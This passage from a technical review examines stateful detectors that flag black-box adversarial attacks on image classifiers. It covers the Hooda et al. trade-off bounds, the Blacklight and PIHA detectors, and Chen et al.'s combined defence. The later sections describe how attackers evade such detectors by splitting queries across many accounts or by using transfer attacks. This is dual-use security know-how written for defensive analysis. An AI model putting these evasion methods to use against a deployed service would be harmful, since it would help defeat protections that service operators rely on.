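Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the factor containing it is the chance that the noise exceeds 0.5 in either direction, which is enough to move an input from the middle of its interval into another one. With a false positive rate of 1%, the detector can catch at most about 95% of queries when β is 0.25, 69% when β is 0.5, and 39% when β is 1. Accepting a false positive rate of 10% helps little, raising the limit at β = 0.5 from 69% to 71%.

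Hooda and colleagues extend the result to detectors that compare images by distance. Let M be the average distance between ordinary queries, and let K_U and K_L be the most and the least that the detector's conversion can stretch a distance. For random noise δ, the bound is equivalent to

$$\alpha^{det} \leq P\left(\|\delta\| \leq \frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha^{fp}}\right)$$

K_U is never smaller than K_L, so the right-hand side of the inequality inside the brackets is at least M. The bound therefore stays close to 1 unless the attacker's noise is typically at least as large as the distance between two unrelated images. It shows the direction of the trade-off but sets no useful limit for ordinary attacks.

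Hooda and colleagues tested two later detectors, Blacklight and PIHA, with up to a million ordinary images. Blacklight rounds pixel values coarsely, fingerprints many short stretches of the image, and counts how many fingerprints match those of an earlier query. Both detectors always produced more false positives when set to catch the same share of more widely spread queries. On ImageNet, both did noticeably worse once β was above 0.01.

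Spreading the queries also makes the attack less effective. In the same experiments, gradients estimated from more widely spread queries raised the classifier's loss less. Hooda and colleagues also offer a theorem for this second trade-off, but it can't be correct as stated, so the evidence is experimental. For very small β, the theorem implies that the estimated gradient is almost certainly about as long as the true one, but the estimate as they define it shrinks to zero with β.

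### What a query record can't catch

A detector that keeps a separate record for each account depends on accounts being hard to get. An attacker with many accounts can divide the queries among them so that no single record contains enough similar images to reveal the attack. A shared record for all users would catch these queries, but it would also flag popular pictures that many people upload.

Ordinary users also send similar images, such as several shots of the same scene or the nearly identical frames a security camera produces all day. Chen and colleagues set their threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images if a user submitted them all in random order. Those 50,000 images are mostly unrelated, so the false positive rate for a security camera could be far higher. Even a user who submitted them would trigger about 50 flags, and the first could close the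 account. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real services may need a lower false positive rate.

Some attackers need very few queries. An attacker who will accept any misclassified image can submit ordinary photographs until the classifier makes a mistake, which takes about 13 attempts on average if the classifier is 92% accurate. A transferred attack may need only one query, to submit the finished image. The attacker may first have to query the system to train the substitute model, and a stateful detector can look for those queries too. Hooda and colleagues cite a defence that made an attacker use up to 65 accounts to copy one model. But an attacker who can find suitable training data elsewhere doesn't need to make these queries.

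Chen and colleagues therefore combine their detector with a classifier trained on adversarial examples from several other networks. FGSM images transferred from a network outside that group fooled an ordinary classifier 73.8% of the time and the new classifier 14.4% of the time. The new classifier's error rate on unaltered images is about the same, at 14.6%, but that is nearly twice the ordinary classifier's 7.8%.
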